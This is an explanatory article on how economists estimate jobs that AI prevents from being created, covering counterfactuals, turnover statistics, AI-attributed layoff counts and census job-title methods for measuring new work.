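# Measuring the jobs that AI prevents from being created

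## Jobs destroyed and jobs never created

Artificial intelligence (AI) can lower employment in two ways. An employer can dismiss people whose work AI now does, or it can keep its current staff and hire fewer people than it otherwise would. Dismissals leave a record because specific people lose specific jobs, but hiring that never happens leaves no record. To measure it, economists have to estimate what employment would have been without AI, called the *counterfactual*, and compare that estimate with observed employment. A *prevented job* is a position that would exist at a given date without AI but does not, and from which no employer dismissed anyone.

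*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported in November that the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, and suggested that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the economist Gad Levanon, put the gap in the main American office industries at roughly 3 million by early 2026. Both figures are the difference between counterfactual and observed employment, so they depend on the method used to construct the counterfactual.

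### Jobs, tasks, occupations and titles

The standard definitions of a job and an occupation come from the *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour. A job is the work that one person does, or the tasks "meant to be performed" by one person. An occupation is a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are very similar. A task is a unit of work that produces some output, such as reconciling a bank account or answering a complaint. A job title is the name that a worker or employer gives to a job, and it is usually narrower than an occupation. The US Census Bureau keeps a list of titles, the Census Alphabetical Index, which its staff use to sort survey answers into occupations. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reports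 that "artificial intelligence specialist" entered the list in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018.

AI can reduce the number of workers an employer needs without taking over every task in any job. Suppose software takes over three of an accountant's ten tasks, and each task takes the same time. Each accountant still has seven tasks to do, but if the volume of work stays the same, a firm that needed ten accountants now needs seven. It can get there by not replacing the next three who leave.

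The words "meant to be performed" mean that a job can exist with nobody in it. For example, a nursing job exists while a hospital is still advertising for someone to fill it. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, counts a paid post as vacant only if the employer is actively looking for someone from outside and intends to fill it. A vacancy becomes a prevented job when the employer no longer intends to fill it because of AI.

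### How a job goes missing

An *unopened post* is a prevented job in an existing occupation that an employer would have added but did not, as when a bank's lending grows and it manages without another loan officer. An *unrefilled post* is one that an employer left empty after its holder quit, retired or moved. The remaining possibility is that a whole kind of work never emerges. *New work* means job titles, and the specialised tasks behind them, that were absent from an earlier official list. Economists measure it by comparing editions of the census index. If AI does from the start what a new sort of specialist would have done, no employer ever plans to hire one.

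Employers distinguish between adding a post and refilling one. Schoefer and Mercan (2019), in *Jobs and Matches*, used a German survey of 7,500 to 15,000 workplaces a year from 2000 to 2015, which asked employers why they had opened the last post they filled. In 56% of cases the employer was replacing someone who had left, in about 35% it was adding a permanent job, and in about 8% it was meeting a temporary rise in demand. The 56% may include some replacements for workers who were laid off, because the survey does not cleanly separate layoffs from quits. In a second data set, of West German workplaces with at least 50 employees, each extra quit was associated with 0.74 to 1.0 extra hires. Schoefer and Mercan argue that employers normally refill a post because they have already paid the one-off cost of creating it. They compare a new job to building an office and a replacement hire to filling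 an empty one.

Their estimate also gives a rough baseline for unrefilled posts. At the lower end of the range, employers did not replace about a quarter of the workers who quit in the years before generative AI, so only posts left empty beyond the ordinary rate can count as prevented jobs. Workers are a poor source on whether growth or a departure created their opening, because many new hires may not know, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) notes in its *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions*.

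### The hiring identity and a worked example

Everyone who joins a payroll is a hire and everyone who leaves it is a separation, which gives an identity:

change in employment = hires − separations

Separations include quits, layoffs and discharges, and other departures such as retirements, transfers to other locations and deaths, according to BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*. BLS's *Divergence Fax*, a guidance sheet for employers, gives the example of a firm that has 10 staff in December, hires five, loses one and has 14 in January. In reported figures, the change in employment does not always equal hires minus separations, partly because BLS counts hires and separations over the whole month but takes employment from the pay period that includes the 12th.

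Net job growth is the small difference between large numbers of hires and separations. American employers made 68.9 million hires in 2018 and recorded 66.1 million separations, which added about 2.8 million people to payrolls. If they had made 1% fewer hires, with no more layoffs or other separations, the gain would have been about 2.1 million, a quarter less.

The number of prevented jobs follows from the gap in employment once the dismissals come out of it:

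prevented jobs = (counterfactual employment − actual employment) − dismissals due to AI

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 jobs, loses 120 people a year to quits and plans to grow by 3%. It needs 150 hires, 30 for growth and 120 to replace the people who quit. The table compares that plan with three things the firm might do once it uses AI.

| | Quits | Dismissals due to AI | Hires | Posts at year end | Short of plan | Prevented jobs |
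|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without AI | 120 | 0 | 150 | 1,030 | – | – |
| Replaces every leaver, adds nobody | 120 | 0 | 120 | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Also leaves 20 vacated posts empty | 120 | 0 | 100 | 980 | 50 | 50 |
| Also dismisses 10 people | 120 | 10 | 100 | 970 | 60 | 50 |

If the firm replaces every leaver and adds nobody, its headcount stays the same and nobody loses a job, but 30 planned posts are never opened. If it also doesn't refill 20 vacated posts, it ends the year 50 posts short of plan. Dismissing ten people widens the gap to 60, but the number of prevented jobs stays at 50, because the ten dismissals count as *displacement*, the loss of existing jobs or tasks to a technology.

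Replacements make up 80% of this firm's planned hiring, more than in the German survey but less than the roughly 93% that Schoefer and Mercan estimate for the United States by rough extrapolation. BLS's *Occupational openings and separations* explains that in most occupations, departures create many more openings than growth does. An employer with that much turnover can shrink considerably without dismissing anyone.

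Counting missing hires instead of missing posts can overstate the number of jobs never created. Suppose other employers in the area are also hiring less, so only 90 people quit the firm during the year. The firm hires 90 people to stay at 1,000, which is 60 fewer than it planned. Only 30 posts are missing, as before. The other 30 hires did not happen because the people they would have replaced stayed in their jobs. This effect can be large. Schoefer and Mercan report that monthly quits in the United States fell from 2.5 to 1.5 per 100 workers during the Great Recession, and that hiring fell with them.

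The firm's plan cannot include job titles that nobody has thought of yet, so the table covers only posts that were not opened or not refilled. Accounting for new kinds of work that never appear requires a wider account of how technology changes the demand for labour.

### The task model

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, economists now at MIT and Yale, have developed the account on which much of this research draws. In their task model, making anything requires many tasks, and firms give each task either to people or to capital, meaning machines and software. Automation moves tasks from people to capital, which is the displacement effect. It also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more labour for the tasks that people still do. That is the productivity effect. Technology can also create tasks in which people have the advantage, and these bring labour back into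 production, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. In its simplest form:

change in labour demand = productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect

Suppose that in one year the productivity effect adds 2% to labour demand, displacement subtracts 3%, and new tasks add 2%, so demand grows by 1%. Growth would fall to zero if displacement rose to 4%, or if displacement stayed at 3% but new tasks added only 1%. In the second case, weaker creation of new tasks reduces labour demand by as much as faster automation does in the first, although machines take over no more existing work than in the original example.

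Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, applied this accounting to American industries. They attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The equation omits technology that makes workers or machines better at tasks they already do. The effect of such technology depends on substitution patterns, as Restrepo and his co-authors explain in a review of the model (2025). Labour demand also differs from the number of jobs. If wages fall far enough, weaker demand can leave employment little changed.

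Economists have long had a reason to doubt that prevented jobs could add up to much. In 1891 the British economist David Schloss mocked the theory of the "Lump of Labour", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Economists usually reason that higher productivity makes people richer, and because people's wants have no limit, there will always be more work. Autor and colleagues agree that the amount of work is not fixed, but argue that labour demand keeps pace with productivity only if workers' share of national income holds steady, and that in the United States this share has fallen by about 6 percentage points, or 10%, since the early 2000s.

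They also point to cases in which a machine replaced people almost completely within one set of tasks. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, which ran the US telephone network as a monopoly, installed mechanical switching city by city, and the number of telephone operators in each city that made the change fell by 50 to 80% within a decade. (A percentage like that mixes operators whom the company dismissed with posts that it left empty or never opened.)

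The range of work people do has widened to include software, health care, entertainment and much else. Automation alone would have narrowed it, and Autor and colleagues credit new work for the widening. The optimistic case therefore depends on new work continuing to appear, however strong the reply to Schloss is.

Whether AI will help or hinder the creation of new work is in dispute. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, sort technological change into five types: it can augment labour, augment capital, automate tasks, open expert tasks to people from other fields, or create new tasks. They consider only the creation of new tasks unambiguously good for workers. At an event on the essay, Acemoglu granted that AI has great potential to create tasks but warned that "this is not the direction that AI is going", according to The Hamilton Project,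 the Brookings Institution programme that published the essay. Testing this judgement about where developers are heading would take a count of the new work that has appeared and an estimate of how much should have.

### What an estimate has to fix first

An estimate of prevented jobs needs a date because the number can change over time. If the 1,000-post firm would have kept growing by 3% a year but AI holds it at 1,000, it is 30 posts short after one year and about 61 short after two. If the firm has only delayed its expansion, the 30 jobs missing in the first year may have been created by the second.

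It also needs a population, which may be a firm, an industry, an occupation, an age group or a country. Levanon's 3 million covers everyone on the payroll in finance, insurance, information, professional services and business services. It therefore includes a security guard on a bank's own payroll but not an accountant who works for a hospital.

"Without AI" can mean several things, and the choice can determine whether AI appears to have prevented jobs or saved them. Levanon asks where employment would be if generative AI had never arrived. In that case the example firm, which now has 1,000 posts, would have 1,030, so AI has prevented 30. But suppose AI exists, competitors use it to cut their prices, and this firm alone declines to adopt it. It might lose customers and shrink to 990 posts, in which case adopting AI saved 10 jobs. If the firm had instead adopted AI more slowly, it might have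 1,015 posts, and its faster adoption would have prevented 15. All three comparisons are valid, but a researcher who compares firms that use AI with firms that do not is closer to the second than to the first, and cannot simply present the result as the effect of AI's invention.

Finally, an estimate is either *gross*, which counts only the jobs prevented, or *net*, which subtracts from that count the jobs that AI adds and the workers who find employment elsewhere as a result. If the firm's software supplier creates 10 jobs, and 12 of the people the firm would have hired fill jobs elsewhere that would not otherwise have existed, the gross figure is 30 and the net figure is 8.

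Subtracting actual from counterfactual employment already nets out some of the jobs that AI creates. If the firm left 35 ordinary posts unopened but hired five AI specialists it would not otherwise have needed, it would still finish the year with 1,000 people, and the formula would give 30 prevented jobs, although the gross number is 35.

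## Why layoff counts and unemployment rates miss these jobs

Most labour statistics record events, such as an employer announcing a layoff, someone joining a payroll, or a person without a job starting to look for one. When an employer decides not to open a post, there is no such event to record. Some of the standard American measures still change when hiring slows, but only one of them, a private count of layoff announcements, records reasons.

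### What triggers a count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month by the cause they give. It has listed AI separately since 2023. The firm counts plans, and CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, warns that the report does not separate cuts due soon from cuts due much later. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the total for November 2026 at 75,321 and mentioned Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) notes that some cuts are early retirements. The count can therefore include a company that shrinks without dismissals, but only if it announces the plan.

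Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, employers with at least 100 full-time staff must give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. Most states publish the notices as they arrive. The Act does not cover voluntary departures or retirements. At a site with 1,000 full-time staff, a layoff that does not close a whole unit normally requires notice only if at least 330 people lose their jobs, though some states set lower thresholds.

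The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) is the official monthly source on turnover and covers nonfarm private employers and all levels of government. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) defines openings as positions open on the last business day of the month, and layoffs and discharges as separations that the employer initiates. In September 2026, employers had 7.5 million openings, made 5.4 million hires, and recorded 3.4 million quits and 1.6 million layoffs and discharges. The bureau does not ask employers why they hired fewer people than before.

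Every two years BLS also adds the Displaced Worker Supplement, a set of questions about lost jobs, to its household survey. The supplement covers people aged 20 or over who lost or left a job in the previous three years because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. The headline figures include only people who had held the job for at least three years, so they omit a junior employee laid off after one year.

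Business Employment Dynamics (BED) draws on employers' unemployment insurance records. Each quarter, with a delay of about seven months, BLS compares the headcount of every private workplace with its headcount a quarter earlier. Gross job gains are the total increase at workplaces that opened or grew, and gross job losses are the total decrease at workplaces that shrank or closed. A "job loss" in BED can occur without a dismissal, because a workplace also shrinks when people quit and the employer does not replace them.

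The unemployment rate comes from the household survey every month. It is the share of the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, that has no job, is available for work and has searched in the past four weeks. (People waiting for recall from a temporary layoff count too.)

Researchers also track the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. A common index of how much it has changed is

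D = ½ × the sum over all occupations of |share now − share at the start|

If D is 5%, then 5% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

The table applies each measure to the 1,000-post firm from the earlier example over one year. It assumes that the firm has one site, that half its posts are for analysts, and that the planned growth and the 20 empty posts are all analyst posts.

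| Measure | Published | Plan without AI | Replaces every leaver, adds nobody | Also leaves 20 vacated posts empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced layoffs (Challenger) | Monthly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WARN notices | As filed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layoffs and discharges (JOLTS) | Monthly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Displaced workers | Every two years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hires (JOLTS) | Monthly | 150 | 120 | 100 |
| Gross job gains (BED) | Quarterly | 30 | 0 | 0 |
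| Gross job losses (BED) | Quarterly | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Extra unemployed people | Monthly | 0 | 0 to 30 | 0 to 50 |
| Change in the firm's occupational mix (D) | Monthly | 1.5% | 0% | 1.0% |

All four layoff measures stay at zero. The 20 unrefilled posts count as gross job losses because somebody used to hold them. The 30 unopened posts only make job gains lower than they would have been, which a reader of the statistics could not notice without knowing the firm's plan.

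In the example, the fall in hires equals the number of prevented jobs only because quits are held at 120. In the September 2026 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, finance and insurance employers made 104,000 hires, down from 152,000 a year earlier. Separations also fell, from 151,000 to 112,000. This drop of 39,000 offset most of the 48,000 drop in hires, so the industry's monthly balance moved only from a gain of 1,000 jobs to a loss of 8,000. However, one month's figures for one industry are noisy.

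Across the whole economy in 2025, by contrast, most of the drop in hiring reflected slower job growth. Employers made 63.0 million hires, 1.5 million fewer than in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while separations fell by only about 250,000. Slower job growth therefore accounted for roughly 1.25 million of the missing hires. New tariffs and large cuts to the federal workforce also came that year, and JOLTS data cannot separate their effects from AI's.

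*White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in October openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, fields that seem among the most vulnerable to AI. If employers in these fields were steadily abandoning plans for new jobs, openings should have fallen. But an opening is weaker evidence than a hire, because it stays in the count for as long as the employer keeps looking, and the economy-wide hiring rate stayed at 3.4%.

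### The 208,000 layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most widely quoted figure for AI's effect on American jobs comes from Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, two economists at the bank Goldman Sachs. They found that companies had blamed AI for 208,000 job cuts between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). They counted only layoffs that a company announced and attributed to AI, so the figure leaves out hiring freezes, jobs that were never advertised and teams that shrank as people left.

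Total layoffs over the same 42 months were about 72 million. FRED's *Layoffs and Discharges*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes from JOLTS data, shows 19.8 million in 2023, 20.1 million in 2024 and 21.2 million in 2025, and an average of about 1.73 million a month from May to September 2026. The estimate adds two-thirds of the 2023 total, the 2024 and 2025 totals, and ten months at the 2026 average. The 208,000 are 0.3% of that, or about 5,000 a month. A one-month change in total layoffs has to reach about 234,000 to be statistically significant in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes*, so layoffs due to AI could increase several times over without a detectable effect on the official total.

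The 72 million include people fired for misconduct and seasonal staff whose work ended, and most employers never announce their cuts. It is more accurate to compare the cuts attributed to AI with all announced cuts. Challenger counted 214,218 cuts that employers attributed to AI from 2023 through November 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That is about 6% of the roughly 3.4 million cuts Challenger counted in those years.

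The share of announced job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. It was 7% in January 2026 and 40% in May, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). It was about 3% in October and 28% in November, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Swings this large more likely reflect which large companies announced cuts in a given month, and what they said about them, than changes in how much employers used AI.

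Companies can blame AI for layoffs that had another cause. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that money for jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres may attribute the cuts to AI even though no software does the work of the people who left. Blaming AI is also more flattering than admitting a hiring mistake, and Challenger attributed the technology industry's cuts in 2025 to over-hiring as well as the shift to AI.

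Layoff counts can just as easily understate AI's role. In 2025 employers attributed 54,836 cuts to AI, but Challenger, Gray & Christmas listed another 20,219 under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". Including those would raise the AI count by 37%. Employers gave no reason for 21,918 cuts and attributed 133,611 to "restructuring", which can cover almost any cause. A firm that cuts jobs after losing customers to a rival with cheaper, AI-based services will probably cite market conditions.

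The timing of layoffs adds to the undercount. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Briggs's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, layoffs that AI made possible will be easy to blame on a recession.

The formula for prevented jobs subtracts dismissals due to AI from the employment gap, so errors in the layoff count carry over into the estimate. If AI caused the whole 1.5 million white-collar gap and all 208,000 layoffs were part of it, AI would have prevented about 1.3 million jobs. If the true number of dismissals were three times as high, the estimate would be below 0.9 million.

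Goldman treats its layoff count as only part of AI's effect. Its model put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, more than twice the monthly average of layoffs in the count. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that an August analysis by the bank found AI-related hiring headwinds "clearly visible" but confined to a narrow set of industries and workers.

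### What workers can report

Another way to count displacement is to ask workers. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey 1,250 employed American adults between July 30 and August 4, 2026. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) reports that about 3% said they had lost a job due to AI since 2023 and 95% said they had not. About 6% said they had landed a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion or advancement.

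More than 160 million Americans have jobs, so 3% would be almost 5 million people, over 20 times Goldman's count. Part of the difference must come from employers that never announce their layoffs. Part may come from workers who wrongly blame AI; Dixon says they can hardly know for sure whether it was responsible. The 3% is also only about 38 respondents, so a handful of careless answers could matter.

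Dixon points out that nobody in the sample was jobless, so it excluded anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. In Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI*, 13% of people who had lost a job in the year to mid-2025 blamed AI, and 14% were unsure. The survey had 139 respondents and a margin of error of 10 points. In an Ipsos poll for the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, 41% of unemployed respondents said AI had already harmed their field, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026). That question concerns a whole field, so it is weak evidence of how many respondents lost their own jobs to AI.

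A larger sample that included the unemployed would still miss prevented jobs, because Dixon asked whether respondents had "lost a job due to AI". A graduate who would have joined the example firm as an analyst but now works in a shop would correctly answer no, since she never had the job to lose. She also could not know about the post, because the firm never advertised it. Only the firm could report it, and employer surveys are a separate kind of evidence.

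The survey counts jobs that AI has created, because the people who hold them can report them, and this is how Dixon arrives at 6%. It misses the jobs that AI has prevented, since nobody holds them. Comparing the 6% with the 3% therefore doesn't show that AI has created more work than it has removed.

### Where the people who were not hired appear

Suppose the 30 people whom the firm would have hired are all recent graduates. Five are looking for their first job, so BLS counts them as unemployed "new entrants". Three more are looking but worked before their studies, so they count as unemployed "reentrants". Twelve take jobs in shops, restaurants and call centres, and the survey counts them as employed. Seven stay at university for another degree and do not look for work, and three give up looking. Those ten are outside the labour force, so only eight of the 30 add to unemployment.

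These proportions are invented, but they show how much the outcome depends on choices made outside the firm. The American labour force is roughly 170 million people. If everyone missing from the 1.5 million white-collar jobs were unemployed, they would account for about 0.9 points of the unemployment rate, which was 4.1% in October. If only eight in 30 were unemployed, they would account for about 0.24 points. BLS can distinguish a monthly change in the rate from sampling error only when it is about 0.2 points or more. This gap built up over several years, so its average monthly effect would be well below that threshold.

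The unemployment may also appear among other people. If the twelve graduates in shops and call centres take jobs that people without degrees would have had, some of those people will be out of work, and the figures will record a problem that began in office hiring as unemployment among less educated workers.

New entrants are the published category closest to the people affected by prevented jobs. But their number also rises when a large class graduates or a good job market encourages more people to start looking for work, and BLS cannot tell which occupation a new entrant would have joined. Payroll studies of young workers follow this group more directly.

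### Changes in the occupational mix

An occupational index tracks the jobs themselves, so it does not depend on where would-be entrants end up. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* describes an analysis, published with the Budget Lab at Yale, of the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure (how far AI can speed up their tasks) stayed remarkably steady. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the change had begun before ChatGPT. Brookings also found no rise in AI exposure among the unemployed.

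Brookings acknowledges that the method might miss a small effect, like a small fire on the stove, but says it "would clearly detect if the house was burning down". It also says the results are compatible with AI contributing to unemployment among people early in their careers.

This method handles prevented jobs poorly because the index compares the present mix with a past one, not with the mix that would have existed without AI. In the table, the firm without AI has 530 analysts among 1,030 staff, so their share rises from 50% to 51.5% and D is 1.5%. If AI leads the firm to stop adding analysts, the mix does not change and D is zero. If the firm also leaves 20 analyst posts empty, D is only 1.0%. In both cases, AI makes the index smaller. If exposed occupations were set to expand after 2022, a steady share would be a sign that something had held them back. If they were not, a steady share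 is as reassuring as Brookings takes it to be. The index alone cannot show which is true.

The finding about the unemployed is also incomplete, because it leaves out new entrants. The household survey records an unemployed person's most recent job, and new entrants have never worked, so they cannot be given an exposure score.

### What a large shock would do

The standard measures are timely. Challenger published its November figures on December 3, and JOLTS figures for October came out on December 1. Challenger's annual totals go back to 1989, so recent layoffs can be compared with earlier ones. Layoff figures also rose as soon as the pandemic struck. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual layoffs and discharges levels by industry and region, not seasonally adjusted* shows 40.8 million layoffs and discharges in 2020 and 17.1 million in 2021. Layoffs are now about 1% of employment a month,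 near historic lows, so these measures are good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass dismissals.

Defenders can also argue that a severe enough fall in hiring would push up unemployment even if no employer dismissed anyone. Labour economists often describe the rate with a simple formula. If a fraction s of employed people become unemployed each month and a fraction f of unemployed people find work, and the labour force is stable, the rate settles at

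u = s / (s + f)

With a job-separation rate (s) of 1.5% and a job-finding rate (f) of 35%, unemployment is 4.1%. If AI made jobs harder to find and f fell by a tenth, to 31.5%, unemployment would rise to about 4.5%, and the increase would be visible in a few months of data.

By the same formula, unemployment can stay flat while hiring weakens. If s also falls by a tenth, because employers dismiss fewer people and fewer workers quit without another job lined up, the rate returns to 4.1%. A larger drop in hiring is harder to offset. If f fell by a third and s did not change, unemployment would reach 6%. To keep it at 4.1%, s would also have to fall by a third, and with layoffs already near historic lows, employers have little room to cut them that far.

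## Counting new kinds of work from census job titles

Hiring and unemployment figures sort people into existing occupations, so they cannot show whether new kinds of work are appearing more slowly than before. To measure new work, economists compare editions of the Census Alphabetical Index of job titles to find when each title appeared and estimate how many people hold it. This counts the new work that did appear, but estimating how much AI prevented also requires an estimate of how much would have appeared without it.

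### From a survey answer to a listed title

The US census first asked about occupations in 1820 and has let people answer in their own words since 1850 (Beckhusen 2020, *Recent Changes in the Census Industry and Occupation Classification Systems*). The question is now part of the American Community Survey, a large household survey that the Census Bureau runs every year. According to the bureau's *About Occupation*, the form asks for a person's main occupation, with "entry-level plumber" as one example, and then for the person's most important activities or duties. Researchers call these answers write-ins.

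The Census Bureau receives more than 2 million write-in answers about industry and occupation each year, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about Industry and Occupation*. Software tries to assign each person an industry code and an occupation code. If it fails, clerks in Jeffersonville, Indiana, look up the answers in the Bureau's index. The index now has over 33,000 occupation titles, each belonging to one of about 570 occupation codes.

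When census coders keep meeting a write-in that fits no existing title, they bring it to managers, who decide whether it is distinct enough and common enough to add to the index (Autor, Chin and colleagues, *New Frontiers*, 2024). Because a title must be common, it usually joins the index well after the work begins. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910, but "Airplane designer" did not enter the index until 1950. Restaurants had employed sommeliers long before "Sommelier" entered in 2010, but until then there were too few of them for the bureau to separate them from other restaurant servers.

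### Finding the new titles

The Census Bureau does not mark which job titles it has added, so researchers have to identify them. Jeffrey Lin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, developed the method. *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (Lin 2011) uses revisions to official job classifications to compare how quickly American cities adapt to new technology. The working-paper version (Lin 2009) describes the procedure in detail.

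Lin compared titles because the broader occupation codes often change for administrative reasons. In 2010, the Census Bureau counted project management analysts under "managers, all other". In 2018 it gave them their own code, as Beckhusen notes, although their work had not changed. Between those two years the bureau deleted 125 codes and added 155.

Comparing titles has a milder version of the same problem. The Census Bureau's *Industry and Occupation*, a guide to the 2000 index, explains that many multi-word titles appear in every possible word order to help coders find them. The bureau also rewords outdated titles and removes gendered ones such as "Key boy". A naive comparison would count many of these changes as new work. When Lin compared the 1977 and 1991 editions of a similar list, the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, official conversion tables showed that 310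 apparently new titles were old ones with a new name or code. Including them would have made his final list of 830 new titles more than a third longer.

Autor and colleagues extended the method to cover 1940 to 2018. They paired titles in successive editions of the index using fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text are. They then checked the unpaired titles by hand and removed rewordings. For example, they rejected "Software applications developer" because "Software developer" was already on the list. To count as new, a title had to add a specialisation, a method or tool, or a professional or educational requirement.

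| Edition | New title probably due to changes in taste, income or population | New title probably due to technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Tattooer | Airplane designer |
| 1970 | Mental-health counselor | Engineer computer application |
| 1990 | Conference planner | Circuit layout designer |
| 2000 | Amusement park worker | Artificial intelligence specialist |
| 2010 | Sommelier | Technician, wind turbine |
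| 2018 | Drama therapist | Cybersecurity analyst |

Few of these are entirely new activities. Many are specialised versions of older trades, like electricians who install solar panels, or niche services that grew, like nail care.

The count can depend heavily on the rules for discarding titles. As a check, Lin built alternative lists with a different procedure. It produced 814 new titles for 1990 to 2000, close to his preferred 840, but only 89 for 1977 to 1991, compared with his preferred 830. His conclusions about cities held up with other measures of new work, but estimates of whether new work was appearing faster or slower in the 1980s would differ greatly between the two lists.

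The dates when new titles entered the index are more reliable. Autor and colleagues measured how often each title appeared in digitised English-language books, and the median new title entered the index in the decade when its use peaked or the decade before. The index therefore doesn't seem to pick up titles that never catch on, though use in books doesn't measure how many people held each title.

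### Estimating how many people do new work

Public census files give each worker's occupation code but not the title, so Lin had to estimate employment in new titles. His method, called imputation, assumes that workers are spread evenly across the titles within an occupation:

people in new work = people in the occupation × (new titles ÷ all titles)

In an example from Autor and colleagues' 2026 paper, an occupation has 200 titles, 10 of them new, so the method puts 5% of its workers in new work. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that new titles have as many workers, on average, as old ones. If each of the 190 old titles had 2,000 workers and each of the 10 new ones had 500, the true share would be 1.3%.

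With this method, Lin estimated that 8.5% of workers in 1980 did work that was missing from the 1965 list. The share was 8.2% in 1990, measured against the 1977 list, and 4.4% in 2000, measured against the 1990 list. Lin warns against comparing these estimates directly over time, because the first two come from the Labor Department's dictionary and the third from the census index, which has more than twice as many titles. The lower figure for 2000 is therefore not good evidence that the creation of new work halved in the 1990s.

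The best-known figure in this field comes from Autor and colleagues, who applied imputation to eight decades of job titles and estimated in 2024 that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs. The researchers call these estimates approximate.

Tests of the even-spread assumption have given mixed results. Lin used a special version of a 1971 survey in which staff had coded workers by detailed title. The share of an occupation's titles that were new accounted for 64% of the variation in the share of its workers who held new titles, and new titles had, if anything, more workers than old ones. But only 3,885 of the dictionary's 12,695 titles appeared in the survey, and most new titles had few workers or none. Autor and colleagues ran a similar test on the complete 1940 census. Occupations with more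 new titles had more people in them, but the number of people rose less than proportionally with the number of titles.

### Matching individual answers to titles

In 2026 the same team avoided imputation by going back to the write-ins. Because the recent ones are confidential, the researchers worked inside a secure federal data centre. Their sample was 18.4 million employed respondents aged 16 to 64 from 2011 and from 2014 to 2023. They matched each person's write-in to the most similar index title within the same occupation, and counted the person as doing new work if that title had entered the index since 1970.

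The software compares two titles by cutting each into overlapping three-character pieces and scoring how many they share, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. A score below 0.5 is too weak for the match to count as new work, and the researchers then treat the person as doing existing work. A simplified calculation that gives every piece the same weight shows how the threshold operates (the actual software gives rarer pieces more weight):

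score = shared pieces ÷ √(pieces in the answer × pieces in the title)

"Technician wind turbine" has 21 pieces. If a respondent writes "wind turbine tech", that title has 15 pieces, with 12 shared, so the score is 0.68 and the respondent counts as doing new work. If a colleague with the same job writes "wind tech", that title has 7 pieces, with 6 shared, so the score is 0.49 and the colleague counts as doing existing work.

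The researchers apply the threshold only to new titles because they expect most people to be in older kinds of work. The threshold can therefore lower the estimate of new work but not raise it. They report that varying the threshold does not change their findings.

They found that 18.3% of workers were in titles added since 1970. Imputation over the same period gives 32.8%, or about one in three. The gap differs greatly between groups of occupations:

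| Occupational group | New titles as a share of all titles (imputed new work) | Workers matched to new titles |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 44.9% | 7.3% |
| Transportation | 25.1% | 7.2% |
| Professionals | 33.0% | 18.3% |
| Managers | 29.8% | 20.9% |
| Technicians | 38.6% | 39.4% |
| Health services | 43.0% | 53.7% |
| All workers | 32.8% | 18.3% |

Autor and colleagues' main explanation is that imputation treats a new title as fully staffed from the day it enters the index, but people move into new work gradually, and some titles never attract many workers. Sales is the extreme case, where almost half the titles are new but about one worker in fourteen holds one.

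Part of the gap may also come from the direct method, which probably misses some new work. Many people describe their jobs loosely, and the software can't link a cybersecurity analyst who writes only "analyst" on the form to the newer title. The researchers also counted catch-all titles, such as "Computer consultant" with no further detail, as existing work because so many vague answers matched them. The true share is therefore probably somewhat above 18.3%, though the figure for sales suggests it is well below a third.

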